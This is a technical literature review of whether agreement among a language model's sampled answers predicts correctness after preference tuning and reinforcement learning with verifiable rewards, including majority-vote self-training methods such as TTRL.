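The effect is large only for Qwen, where the number of unanimous questions rose from 2 to 57 out of 200. Two other tuned models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B Instruct, had single-cluster rates of 5.5% and 1.0%. Liu compared both with Qwen's base model instead of their own, so these figures mix the effect of tuning with differences between model families. Still, a user can't infer a model's single-cluster rate just from knowing that it is tuned.

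Liu concludes that DPO causes the collapse and SFT doesn't. The Mistral results only weakly support this. The number of unanimous questions rose from three after SFT to eight after DPO, which could be chance. The mean number of groups is a more sensitive measure, and it fell by about 0.6 at each stage.

The Tulu 3 results show the opposite. The mean number of groups rose from 9.02 to 9.31 after DPO and RLVR, and the 0.5% rate after that step comes from a single question. Liu attributes the contrast with Zephyr to differences in the recipe, such as the preference data and the added RLVR stage. That explanation is plausible, but it implies that DPO doesn't always reduce diversity. Qwen3's developers haven't published an SFT-only version, so we don't know which stage caused the largest drop.

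### Error rates on unanimous and split questions

To test whether agreement flags errors, Liu had a small Llama model judge the tuned Qwen3-14B's answers, and the judge marked 45.4% of them wrong. The table compares semantic entropy with token entropy, which Liu measured on a single answer generated at temperature zero.

| AUROC for detecting wrong answers | All questions | Unanimous (40%) | Split (60%) |
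|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.548 | 0.500 | 0.572 |
| Token entropy | 0.599 | 0.603 | 0.587 |

Any set of unanimous questions has an AUROC of 0.500 by definition. Liu treats this value as a central result, but it would be the same even if 99% of the unanimous answers were right, which would make unanimity an excellent sign of correctness. Unanimity is informative if unanimous answers are wrong less often than the rest.

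Liu doesn't report these two error rates, but we can estimate them from the AUROCs. The overall AUROC is an average over all pairs of one wrong and one right answer. A pair counts as 0.5 if both answers come from unanimous questions, and as 0.572 on average if both come from split questions. If only one answer is unanimous, the pair counts as 1 when that answer is right, because the ranking is then correct, and as 0 when it is wrong. For the overall AUROC to be 0.548, about 43% of the unanimous answers and 47% of the others must be wrong.

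On these questions, then, unanimity is almost no guide to correctness. A user who trusted only the unanimous answers, which have a vote share of 1, would be wrong 43% of the time, compared with 45% for a user who trusted every answer. The estimate is rough, since Liu's confidence interval for the overall AUROC, 0.510 to 0.589, allows anything from no gap to a gap of about 13 points. The judge's mistakes don't seem to explain the weak result. In a check, the judge agreed with TruthfulQA's reference answers on only 77% of the questions, but semantic entropy had nearly the same AUROC under both sets of labels (0.533 and 0.524).

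Ties among the unanimous questions also explain little of the weakness. If semantic entropy ranked all questions as well as it ranks those where the samples disagree, its AUROC would be only 0.572. The amount of disagreement between this model's samples is therefore a poor guide to errors even when they do disagree.

Liu gives no AUROC for a base model, so we can't tell whether tuning made agreement uninformative. In Liu's experiments, tuning made Qwen's samples more alike, and the tuned model's agreement was nearly uninformative on TruthfulQA, but the base model's agreement might have been just as uninformative.

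Token entropy does better overall, mostly because it can still rank the unanimous questions. Its lead on split questions is only 0.015. Liu's explanation is that tuning suppresses differences between samples but leaves much of the uncertainty within each answer. The opposite happened in the Mistral models, where Liu measured both. Token entropy fell by 34% from the base model to the DPO version (1.175 to 0.776), while semantic entropy fell by only 13% (2.17 to 1.90).

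### How the measurements affect the result

A base model's wording can make its answers look more diverse than they are. "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" share only about a third of their letter pairs, so Liu's method counts them as different answers. Base models also often vary the form of an answer or continue with unrelated text, which leads the method to count even more answers as different. Liu inspected some of the base responses and found them factually meaningful, but meaningful responses can still give the same answer in different words.

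The Qwen base model's ten samples fall into 9.26 groups on average, close to the maximum of ten, so its semantic entropy can't vary much from question to question. Under this grouping, the base model's entropy might be nearly as bad at flagging errors as the tuned model's, for the opposite reason. Nakkiran and colleagues reduced this problem by extracting a core answer from each response before comparing the answers.

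Liu also grouped the tuned Qwen model's samples as Kuhn and colleagues did, putting answers together when each implied the other. The single-cluster rate on the 200 questions was then between 6% and 9%, depending on which model judged implication, compared with 28.5% when grouping by letter pairs. These rates may be too low, because the method tends to split answers that add different details. Even with this stricter grouping, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.51 on these questions, so it detected errors about as well as chance.

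Longer answers greatly reduced the single-cluster rate when the model and grouping method stayed the same. In Experiment 17, which tested Qwen3-14B on 50 questions and grouped answers by letter pairs, the rate fell from 32% to 8% when the limit rose from 40 to 200 tokens. Part of the drop is mechanical, because two long answers with the same conclusion have more room to differ in wording. The abstract reports that 33.5% of questions remained unanimous at 200 tokens, but this figure isn't directly comparable with the 8% because it comes from Mistral 7B Instruct on 200 questions, with answers grouped by numerical representations of meaning. The abstract also contrasts the 33.5% with 0% for "the base model", but the Mistral experiment didn't include a base model.

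The paper also reports the effect of the similarity threshold inconsistently. In the main text, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the single-cluster rate from 28% to 55%, but in the appendix, raising the threshold lowers the rate. Only the appendix can be right, because a stricter threshold can't merge more answers.

All the main experiments used models compressed to 4 bits per weight. To test whether this mattered, Liu compared 4-bit and 8-bit versions of Mistral 7B Instruct on 30 questions. At a similarity threshold of 0.7, both had a single-cluster rate of 6.7%. At 0.6, the rate was 63.3% for the 4-bit version and 26.7% for the 8-bit version, so the claim that compression has no effect holds at only one of the two thresholds. The 63.3% is also hard to reconcile with the 1.0% for the same 4-bit model in the family comparison, which used a more lenient threshold of 0.4. The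 base and tuned Qwen models were compressed equally, so compression can't explain the gap between them unless it affects tuned models more.

Agreement probably does so badly in large part because TruthfulQA focuses on common misconceptions. Liu also measured diversity on WebQuestions, a set of ordinary search queries, but did not test whether agreement predicted correct answers there.

Li, Dai and Li (2026) found a clearer signal on ordinary questions. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, they tested tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on three question-answering datasets. Before any further training, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78 in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Agreement between a tuned model's samples can therefore still flag many errors, though these results don't show how much better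 the base models would have done.

### Llama 2 before and after tuning

In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on the same 2,000 questions, 1,000 from TriviaQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Meta trained the chat version with SFT and RLHF. Cox and colleagues drew 12 samples for each question at temperature 0.6, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the answers were correct.

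They turned each answer into a vector and added up the variance in every dimension, instead of grouping the answers. A low total means the samples agree. They call the resulting AUROC "calibration", but it measures discrimination. They also tested whether paraphrasing the question helps, because a model may give different answers to different wordings.

| AUROC | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, chat | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, chat |
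|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 samples for one wording | 0.875 | 0.792 | 0.778 | 0.681 |
| 2 samples for each of 6 paraphrases | 0.881 | 0.836 | 0.779 | 0.731 |

With a single wording, the chat model's AUROC was 0.083 lower on TriviaQA and 0.097 lower on Natural Questions. The standard deviations across five runs were at most 0.006, so random variation in sampling can't explain the gaps. This is the most direct evidence here that tuning makes agreement worse at flagging errors. The loss can be partial, though, since the chat model's AUROC remained well above 0.5.

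Paraphrasing barely changed the base model's results but roughly halved the gap. Some of the chat model's uncertainty therefore appears across different wordings of a question but not across repeated samples for one wording. The chat model may answer each wording consistently but give different answers to different wordings.

To test this, Cox and colleagues split the total variance into two parts:

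total variance = average variance within a wording + variance between wordings

The second part comes from the differences between the average answers to each wording. With two paraphrases and six samples for each, it would make up about 17% of the total even if wording had no effect, because averages of six samples vary by chance. Its share was 25.5% for the base model and 32.1% for the chat model on Natural Questions, and 34% and 38% on TriviaQA. Cox and colleagues conclude that post-training makes a model more sensitive to wording. But the share would also rise if tuning only reduced the variance within each wording, so these figures alone don't show that the chat model's answers change more between paraphrases.

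The comparison covers only one pair of 7B models from 2023, and it doesn't separate SFT from RLHF. Each AUROC also depends on which questions that model got wrong. If tuning mainly corrected errors where the samples disagreed, the remaining errors would be harder to flag even if agreement on them hadn't changed. Temperature may matter too, since sampling at 0.6 concentrates both models' samples, and the chat model's were probably more concentrated already.

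Cole and colleagues also studied agreement in PaLM and Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM tuned on example responses. Of the measures they compared, repetition between samples was the most reliable for both models. This suggests that agreement remains useful after SFT, but Flan-PaLM had no preference tuning.

### Errors repeated in every sample

Agreement can't flag a wrong answer that appears in every sample. Li and colleagues found that the tuned Llama 3 8B gave identical text in all ten samples for about 12% of its wrong answers on SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia. The figure would be higher if it also counted cases where the samples repeat an error in different words.

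Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted self-consistent errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They call an error self-consistent if the answer at temperature zero is wrong and 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all have the same meaning as that answer. They tested tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

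Tan and colleagues then tested how well several methods separate each kind of error from correct answers in four models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied across samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors.

As with Liu's unanimous questions, the low figure largely follows from the definition. Self-consistent errors have zero entropy, so a correct answer can tie with them but never have lower entropy. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is half the share of correct answers that are also unanimous. Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC of 0.45 on TriviaQA therefore means that about 90% of its correct answers were unanimous. Two of the eight AUROCs slightly exceed 0.5, which would be impossible if the same samples had both defined the errors and measured the entropy, so this calculation is approximate.

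The results are more useful for estimating how much self-consistent errors reduce the overall AUROC. Let f be the share of errors that are self-consistent. If both tests used similar correct answers, the AUROC of Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA over all errors would be

0.45 f + 0.91 (1 − f)

This gives 0.82 if a fifth of the errors are self-consistent and 0.68 if half are. Preference tuning could therefore make agreement less useful by turning scattered errors into repeated ones, even if accuracy and agreement on correct answers stayed the same. Tan and colleagues tested only tuned models, so their results don't show whether tuning does this. They suggest that repeated errors could come from common misconceptions in the training text or biases from supervised training.

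Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Common misconceptions would tend to produce the same errors in different models, but the Llama model is much larger and may answer more of the questions correctly, so the low overlap doesn't rule out a shared cause. It does mean that a second model can sometimes reveal an error that more samples from the first would only repeat.

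The first model also retains some information about these errors. Its token probabilities detected self-consistent errors poorly, with an average AUROC of 0.56, similar to the 0.603 that Liu found for token entropy on unanimous questions. Small classifiers that Tan and colleagues trained on the model's internal states did better, reaching 0.75–0.86 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. Adding the internal states of a second model as it read the same answer raised the range to 0.81–0.93. Unlike agreement between samples, these classifiers need labelled answers for training and access to the models' internal states.

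## Whether votes still track correctness after reinforcement learning for reasoning

RLVR rewards an answer only if it passes a check, so it doesn't directly promote wrong answers that people like. But samples agree more after RLVR too, and the extra agreement is misleading if it extends to questions the model still gets wrong. Most of the evidence comes from comparing the accuracy of votes with that of single samples. A few experiments also test whether agreement predicts which answers are right.

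### What a vote adds to a single sample

The gain from voting is maj@k minus pass@1. Let c be the share of samples that answer a question correctly. With many samples, the gain on that question is 1 − c if the correct answer wins the vote and −c if it loses. The invented figures below show how the gain changes as answers concentrate, using ten questions where the correct answer wins the vote on seven.

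| | Before | Partly concentrated | Always the plurality answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| c on the seven questions where it wins | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| c on the three questions where it loses | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| **Pass@1** | 0.55 | 0.645 | 0.70 |
| **Accuracy of the vote** | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| **Gain from voting** | 0.15 | 0.055 | 0.00 |

Pass@1 rises by 15 percentage points, but the vote is right on the same seven questions throughout. If a model always gives its plurality answer, all its samples for a question agree, so voting doesn't improve accuracy and agreement can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

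A small gain doesn't prove that vote shares are too high, since a model that is always right has no gain either. But maj@k and pass@1, computed from the same samples, do set limits on the mean vote share. If the vote is right, the vote share equals c. If the vote is wrong, the vote share is at least c and at most 1. Averaging over all the questions gives

pass@1 ≤ mean vote share ≤ pass@1 + (1 − maj@k)

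In the "before" column, the mean vote share must lie between 0.55 and 0.85, so it could be up to 15 points below or above the vote's accuracy. With these limits, we can learn something about calibration from papers that report only accuracy.

### Single samples catching up with the vote

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* compares two Qwen2.5 base models, a 1.5B model specialised in mathematics and a general 3B model, with the same models after RLVR on MATH, a dataset of competition problems. The researchers drew 256 samples at temperature 0.9 for each of the 7,500 training questions and the 500 test questions in MATH-500. The table shows percentages before and after RLVR.

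| Model and questions | Pass@1 | Maj@256 | Gain from voting | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, training | 64.0 → 80.9 | 76.8 → 82.1 | 12.8 → 1.2 | 97.2 → 97.1 |
| 1.5B, test | 60.6 → 74.2 | 72.0 → 80.8 | 11.4 → 6.6 | 97.2 → 97.0 |
| 3B, training | 59.3 → 67.9 | 80.9 → 82.2 | 21.6 → 14.3 | 92.7 → 92.1 |
| 3B, test | 54.9 → 63.6 | 76.5 → 79.5 | 21.6 → 15.9 | 95.8 → 95.8 |

The gain from voting is maj@k minus pass@1, so the rise in pass@1 equals the rise in maj@k plus the narrowing of this gap. On the test questions, the 3B model's pass@1 rose by 8.7 points, with 3.0 from the rise in maj@k and 5.7 from the narrowing gap. For the 1.5B model, the rise in maj@k contributed 8.8 points and the narrowing gap contributed 4.8. On the training questions, the narrowing gap accounts for more than two thirds of the rise in pass@1 in both models.

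Much of the extra agreement therefore comes from samples moving toward answers that already won the vote. Even after RLVR, the 3B model's single samples were right on only 63.6% of the test questions, while a vote over the base model's samples was right on 76.5%.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, reported this pattern early: reinforcement learning raised maj@k but not pass@k. The DeepSeek researchers took this to mean that training had made correct answers more likely among those the model could already produce, without adding fundamental new abilities. Pass@256 also barely changes in the table, although other experiments found that it can fall.

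On the test questions, the 3B model's mean vote share was between 54.9% and 78.4% before RLVR and between 63.6% and 84.1% afterward. Given the accuracy of the votes, its vote shares were at most 1.9 points too high on average before RLVR and at most 4.6 points too high afterward. They may well have been too low, as base models' vote shares often are when the models reason. The limits are looser for the 1.5B model, whose vote shares could have been up to 16.6 points too high on average before RLVR and up to 12.6 points afterward. In both models, vote shares that are too low on easy questions could also offset serious overconfidence on hard ones in these averages.

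### Which answers RLVR promotes

RLVR also changed which answers won the vote. For 78 MATH-500 questions, the 1.5B base model answered correctly in 65 to 128 of 256 samples. After RLVR, the correct answer appeared in more than half the samples for 65 of these questions, which guarantees that it wins. Correct answers that were rare in the base model gained much less often. Of another 18 questions that the base model had answered correctly in only one to four samples, 14 had zero to four correct samples after RLVR.

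If RLVR only made existing solutions more frequent, SFT on the base model's own correct responses should have a similar effect. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* tested this with the 1.5B model. Accuracy rose by 10.7 points on the training questions but by only 0.8 points on the test questions, from 62.6% to 63.4%. SFT on the RLVR model's correct responses raised test accuracy to 74.2%, about as high as RLVR itself. So the RLVR model's solutions were different from the base model's and better to learn from, even though the accuracy figures look as if RLVR only raised single samples to the accuracy of the base model's vote.

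Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, provide further evidence that checking for correctness helps. They trained a 4B Qwen3 base model twice, once rewarding correct answers and once rewarding the most common answer among its own samples. The model rewarded for correct answers had more accurate votes on new problems.

Two details of the small-model experiments make the size of the changes less certain. The 1.5B base model received only the question, while its RLVR version also received an instruction to reason step by step, so the instruction may explain some of the difference. For the 3B model, the researchers chose the training step with the highest accuracy on MATH-500, the same questions they used for the final test. This probably exaggerates the improvement slightly.

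### When the gain from voting grows

The gain from voting doesn't always shrink after reinforcement learning. In *Too Correct to Learn*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen3 models with GRPO on the MATH training questions, then tested them on MATH-500 and on problems from harder competitions.

| Model and test | Pass@1 | Maj@16 | Gain from voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, MATH-500 | 70.2 → 83.6 | 77.6 → 89.3 | 7.4 → 5.7 |
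| 1.7B, AIME 2024 | 12.9 → 29.5 | 21.1 → 45.7 | 8.2 → 16.2 |
| 1.7B, AIME 2025 | 11.7 → 22.8 | 16.2 → 29.7 | 4.5 → 6.9 |
| 4B, MATH-500 | 82.5 → 86.4 | 88.3 → 90.1 | 5.8 → 3.7 |
| 4B, AIME 2024 | 24.2 → 32.5 | 33.1 → 43.0 | 8.9 → 10.5 |
| 4B, AIME 2025 | 21.5 → 26.6 | 24.8 → 31.9 | 3.3 → 5.3 |

The gain from voting shrank on MATH-500, which resembles the training questions, but grew on both years of AIME. We should expect this growth when correct answers start out rare. Suppose the correct answer's share rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and no wrong answer has more than 0.3 afterward. The correct answer goes from losing the vote to winning it, so the gain on that question rises from −0.1 to 0.6. If the share then rises to 0.9, the gain falls to 0.1. The average gain can therefore grow while RLVR is making correct answers the most common, then shrink as their share keeps rising.

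Each AIME has only 30 questions, so the 8-point increase for the 1.7B model is between two and three questions. On AMC, an easier competition, the gain from voting hardly changed for either model, even though pass@1 rose by 20 points for the smaller model and 8 for the larger.

Qwen3's developers had already post-trained these starting models, and Liang and colleagues ran them with the long "thinking" mode off. With that mode on, the original 1.7B model scored 28.9% with single samples and 45.4% with votes on AIME 2024, almost the same as the GRPO version scored with it off. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the model returning to a way of reasoning it had already learned.

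How samples are drawn during training also affects majority voting. GRPO gets no training signal from groups in which every answer is correct, so Liang and colleagues tried to make the groups more varied by changing how they drew half of the 16 samples in each. For most tokens in those samples, their method picked uniformly at random from the five most likely candidates, excluding any with a probability below 0.03. On AIME 2025, the 4B model's maj@16 reached 55.1% with this method, compared with 31.9% with ordinary GRPO. Voting also improved accuracy by more, 13.4 points compared with 5.3. This suggests that a model can become more accurate without losing the variety that makes voting useful.

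### Rising confidence in one training run

Ma and colleagues report a more worrying result from training Qwen3-8B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems, again with the thinking mode off. Mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and overconfidence error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Their text attributes both changes to AIME 2024, but according to their table, the two error figures are averages over five mathematics tests. On AIME 2024 alone, the error rose from 0.431 to 0.505.

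Ma and colleagues define confidence in this experiment as the probability of a whole response, the product of its token probabilities, rather than as a vote share. That definition doesn't fit values near 0.9 for long responses, because a 1,000-token response would need an average token probability of about 0.9999. They probably averaged over tokens in some way.

Average token probability is a poor predictor of whether samples reach the same answer. Token-level certainty and agreement between samples moved in opposite directions in two of the models that Wu and colleagues tested.

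The reported numbers also conflict. The ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. With a mean confidence above 0.98 and an accuracy of 42.5% on AIME 2024, it would have to be at least 0.55, but the table gives 0.370. The rising confidence may have been measured on different questions or calculated differently. The formula for the overconfidence error adds up only the parts of the ECE where confidence exceeds accuracy, so the result can't be larger than the ECE, yet the reported value on AIME 2024 is 0.505. Ma and colleagues may have divided by the number of responses in those parts instead of by the total.

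Calibration improved by the usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), which fell on all five mathematics tests as average accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. Ma and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B. Across the three models, ECE fell in 14 of 15 comparisons.

The results for discrimination are mixed. For Qwen3-8B, the AUROC fell on four of the five mathematics tests, and the average across all five fell from 0.776 to 0.749. In a separate run on programming problems, it rose on all three tests, in one case from 0.659 to 0.788. These results concern token probabilities rather than votes, so even a clear drop in the AUROC wouldn't show that votes had become less informative.

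### Agreement on factual questions

Yu and colleagues measured agreement before and after RLVR in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The models labeled "Base" in their tables are the instruction-tuned versions, not models trained only on next-token prediction. Their results therefore show what RLVR adds to earlier tuning, but wouldn't reveal whether that tuning had already made agreement less informative.

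Yu and colleagues trained each model on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, with eight samples per question, and tested it on 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. The models had to answer from memory. The researchers drew 16 samples per test question at temperature 0.7 and used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to judge which answers were correct and which meant the same thing.

The average ECE over the four datasets changed by at most 0.013 in any of the three models, and the average AUROC by at most 0.020. The changes on individual datasets were larger, especially for Llama. The table includes a separate experiment in which Qwen2.5 7B received relevant passages with each question in both training and testing.

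| Model and test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HotpotQA | 19% → 31% | 0.295 → 0.257 | 0.705 → 0.809 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 67% → 69% | 0.077 → 0.090 | 0.842 → 0.827 |
| Llama, MS MARCO (web searches) | 36% → 35% | 0.200 → 0.228 | 0.706 → 0.737 |
| Llama, NQ-Open | 45% → 45% | 0.119 → 0.169 | 0.736 → 0.696 |
| Qwen with passages, HotpotQA | 67% → 78% | 0.075 → 0.071 | 0.759 → 0.767 |
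| Qwen with passages, MuSiQue | 33% → 45% | 0.157 → 0.061 | 0.704 → 0.822 |
| Qwen with passages, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 49% → 59% | 0.191 → 0.149 | 0.677 → 0.750 |

Agreement became more informative mainly where accuracy rose. Training on HotpotQA can't supply the facts needed to answer other questions from memory, so Llama's accuracy on the other three datasets hardly changed, and its ECE got worse on all of them. Finding an answer in a passage is a skill that transfers to new questions. When passages were provided, accuracy rose by 10 to 12 points on all three datasets, including MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, which weren't used in training. Both measures of agreement also improved on all three.

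Yu and colleagues also tested Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B without passages, and the results were similar. In all five models, RLVR lowered the ECE on HotpotQA. On the other datasets, it raised the ECE in 12 of 15 cases, all but one by less than 0.03. The AUROC rose in 6 of the same 15 cases and fell in 9. With 1,000 questions, an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.017, so many of these changes could be due to chance. The drop of 0.040 for Llama on NQ-Open is less likely to be due to chance, but it isn't conclusive.

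Part of Llama's improvement on HotpotQA may come from fewer refusals, which fell from 12.6% of its responses on this dataset before RLVR to 5.3% afterward. When every sample is a refusal, the samples agree but count as wrong. Fewer consistent refusals would therefore raise the AUROC even if the model became no better at distinguishing questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

These measurements also judge correctness by the share of samples that are right, not by whether the vote is right. For the AUROC, a question counts as correct only if at least half of its samples are right. Suppose seven of 16 samples give the right answer and the other nine each give a different wrong answer. The vote is right, but the question counts as wrong, so its low agreement raises the AUROC when it should lower it. Similarly, the ECE compares agreement with the average accuracy of the samples.

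In the measurements by Yu and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues, calibration tends to get slightly worse on questions that RLVR doesn't help the model answer, and it can improve considerably on questions where the training does help. Both papers present damage to calibration as a general effect of RLVR, which is a broader claim than these results support. The experiments that used agreement as the confidence measure covered models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly giving short answers from memory. The training was also light. In the memory-only experiment, it changed Qwen2.5's accuracy by no more than two points on any dataset, so the results for that model are little evidence about heavier training.

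RLVR is more typically used for long mathematical reasoning, where the evidence on agreement comes from maj@k. Majority votes there remain accurate after RLVR, and usually become more accurate, but maj@k doesn't measure how well vote shares distinguish correct majority answers from incorrect ones.

### Rewarding agreement only when it is right

RLVR gives every wrong answer a reward of zero, whether the wrong answers agree or not. Yu and colleagues propose a method called Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), which favours agreement among right answers and disagreement among wrong ones. For sample j, let Qⱼ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let aⱼ be the fraction of the other samples in the group with the same meaning. The reward is

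rⱼ = Qⱼ + λ [ Qⱼaⱼ + (1 − Qⱼ)(1 − aⱼ) ]

The weight λ grows from 0.8 to 1.2 during training.

Suppose four of eight samples are right, three give the same wrong answer, and one gives a different wrong answer. At λ = 1, each right answer agrees with three of the seven others and earns 1 + 3/7, or about 1.43. Each copy of the repeated wrong answer disagrees with five of the others and earns 5/7, or about 0.71. The lone wrong answer disagrees with all seven and earns 1.00. The average is 1.11, so GRPO raises the probability of the right answer and lowers the probability of both wrong ones, especially the repeated one. In Khanbayov and Kurban's terms, scattering the errors increases L, which reduces the vote share needed to guarantee a correct answer.

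The table shows averages over the four datasets in the memory-only experiment. Each cell gives the result for the starting model, then after RLVR, then after CSR.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% / 44.9% / 43.0% | 0.173 / 0.186 / 0.108 | 0.747 / 0.767 / 0.834 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.2% / 33.8% / 32.9% | 0.259 / 0.258 / 0.111 | 0.788 / 0.782 / 0.868 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.9% / 44.3% / 44.3% | 0.201 / 0.206 / 0.130 | 0.743 / 0.748 / 0.805 |

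CSR improved both measures in all three models. Qwen's AUROC on HotpotQA rose from 0.841 to 0.926 even though it almost never refused before training, so fewer refusals can't be the main explanation. The result also doesn't depend much on semantic entropy. Yu and colleagues tried four other ways of calculating confidence from the same samples, and CSR beat both the starting model and RLVR in 23 of 24 comparisons.

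ECE also fell for all three models on all three datasets outside the training data. A model can scatter its wrong answers more than its right ones on new questions only if it has some information about which answers are likely to be right. CSR seems to make that information visible in the samples. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that a model's internal states can reveal errors that its samples repeat unanimously.

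With passages, RLVR had already made agreement much more informative, and CSR added little. Compared with RLVR, CSR lowered average ECE from 0.094 to 0.085 and raised average AUROC from 0.780 to 0.789.

CSR was less accurate than RLVR mainly on HotpotQA, the training dataset. Llama reached 27.0% there with CSR and 30.8% with RLVR. Averaged over the three models, CSR kept about 70% of RLVR's relative improvement on HotpotQA. Neither method changed accuracy much on the other datasets.

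The formula suggests one reason for the loss of accuracy. Suppose one of eight samples is right and the other seven give seven different wrong answers. The right answer agrees with no other sample and gets a reward of 1, while each wrong answer gets λ. The right answer has the highest reward only while λ is below 1. Above that, training makes it less likely. Yu and colleagues start with λ below 1 to protect lone correct answers early in training, when they are most common. When they used only the agreement term, Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA fell to about 3% within 2,000 training questions. For Qwen3-14B, even the usual range of λ reduced accuracy, so they lowered the range to between 0.5 and 0.7.

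CSR also takes more computation, because a judge has to compare all 28 pairs of answers in each group of eight. In one timed run, judging took a third of the training time. When Yu and colleagues replaced the judge's comparisons with a simple measure of word overlap, the average ECE barely changed, but the average AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.06. For Qwen and Mistral, AUROC fell most on MS MARCO, where answers are often full sentences and two answers with the same meaning may share few words.

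## What happens when agreement itself is the reward

RLVR needs questions with known answers. Some researchers remove this requirement by treating the most common answer among the model's samples as correct. A sample earns a reward of 1 if it matches that answer and 0 if it doesn't. This often makes a model more accurate, but it also rewards agreement whether or not the most common answer is right, so high agreement after such training is partly a result of the training objective.

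### The effect on a single question

Suppose a model answers a question 32 times, giving answer A 18 times, answer B 10 times and other answers 4 times. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses these counts to show how a wrong plurality can grow. The table gives the advantage each sample receives under GRPO, first with the vote as the label and then with the true label.

| Answer | Vote as label | True label, A correct | True label, B correct |
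|---|---|---|---|
| A (18 samples) | +0.88 | +0.88 | −0.67 |
| B (10 samples) | −1.13 | −1.13 | +1.48 |
| Others (4 samples) | −1.13 | −1.13 | −0.67 |

If A is correct, the vote and the answer key produce the same update. If B is correct, the vote still raises the probability of A and lowers that of B, the opposite of what the answer key would do. The next 32 samples will probably contain more votes for A, and the process continues until every sample gives A. All the advantages are then zero, so training on this question stops with a vote share of 1, whichever answer is correct.

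*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states as a proposition that the probability of the most likely answer converges to 1, even if that answer is wrong. If this happened on every question, agreement would no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two reasons the label can be wrong. The model's most probable answer may be wrong, or a small sample may favour a less probable answer by chance. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote over 15 samples picks the wrong answer 21% of the time, and a vote over 63 samples does so about 5% of the time. Drawing more samples doesn't help if the model gives the wrong answer 60% of the time.

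### Gains without an answer key

The best-known version of this method is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), from Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025). They trained models on a test set's questions without using its answers. For each question, they drew 64 samples, took the most common answer as the label, and trained on 32 of the samples with GRPO.

The single-sample accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. According to Wilson and colleagues, the accuracy of the majority vote over 64 samples (maj@64) on MATH-500 also rose, from 66.4% to 85.2%.

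The rise in maj@64 is surprising. If training only strengthened each question's existing plurality answer, single samples could match the starting model's vote but not beat it, and the vote itself wouldn't improve. The plurality answer must therefore have changed from wrong to right on many questions. Voting's gain over a single sample also shrank from about 20 points to about 2, although the sampling settings behind these figures may differ slightly.

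Only some of the improvement comes from learning to finish an answer. On the easiest level of MATH-500, the 1.5B version of the model scored 25.9% before TTRL, lower than its 36.3% on level 3, and its responses averaged 2,339 tokens with a limit of 3,072. After TTRL, it scored 71.2% on the easiest level and its responses averaged 624 tokens. Shen and colleagues repeated TTRL with this model on 370 MATH-500 questions and found that the share of responses without a readable answer fell from 33% to 2%. Accuracy among the readable responses also rose, from about 33% to 71%.

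Zuo and colleagues explain why training works even when most labels are wrong. On AIME 2024, the starting model's most common answer, which served as the label, was right for only 37% of questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. When the label was wrong, the model's other wrong answers were so scattered that most of them didn't match it either, so they correctly received a reward of 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit".

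The 92% overstates how good the rewards were. Only samples with the most common answer earned a positive reward, and they made up just 16.6% of the total. With 8% of all rewards wrong, nearly half of the positive ones could have gone to wrong answers. The protection also weakens as training proceeds, because it depends on errors being scattered. Once all the samples for a question agree on a wrong answer, every one of them earns a reward. In a run by Shen and colleagues with a 1.7B Qwen3 model on AIME 2024, only 61% of rewards were correct by the last four updates.

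### How the gains turn into collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the same reward on larger training sets. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 16 questions per step and 32 samples per question, then measured single-sample accuracy on three competitions outside the training data. The model trained with the vote reward on MATH or older AIME problems matched the peak accuracy of a model trained on true labels.

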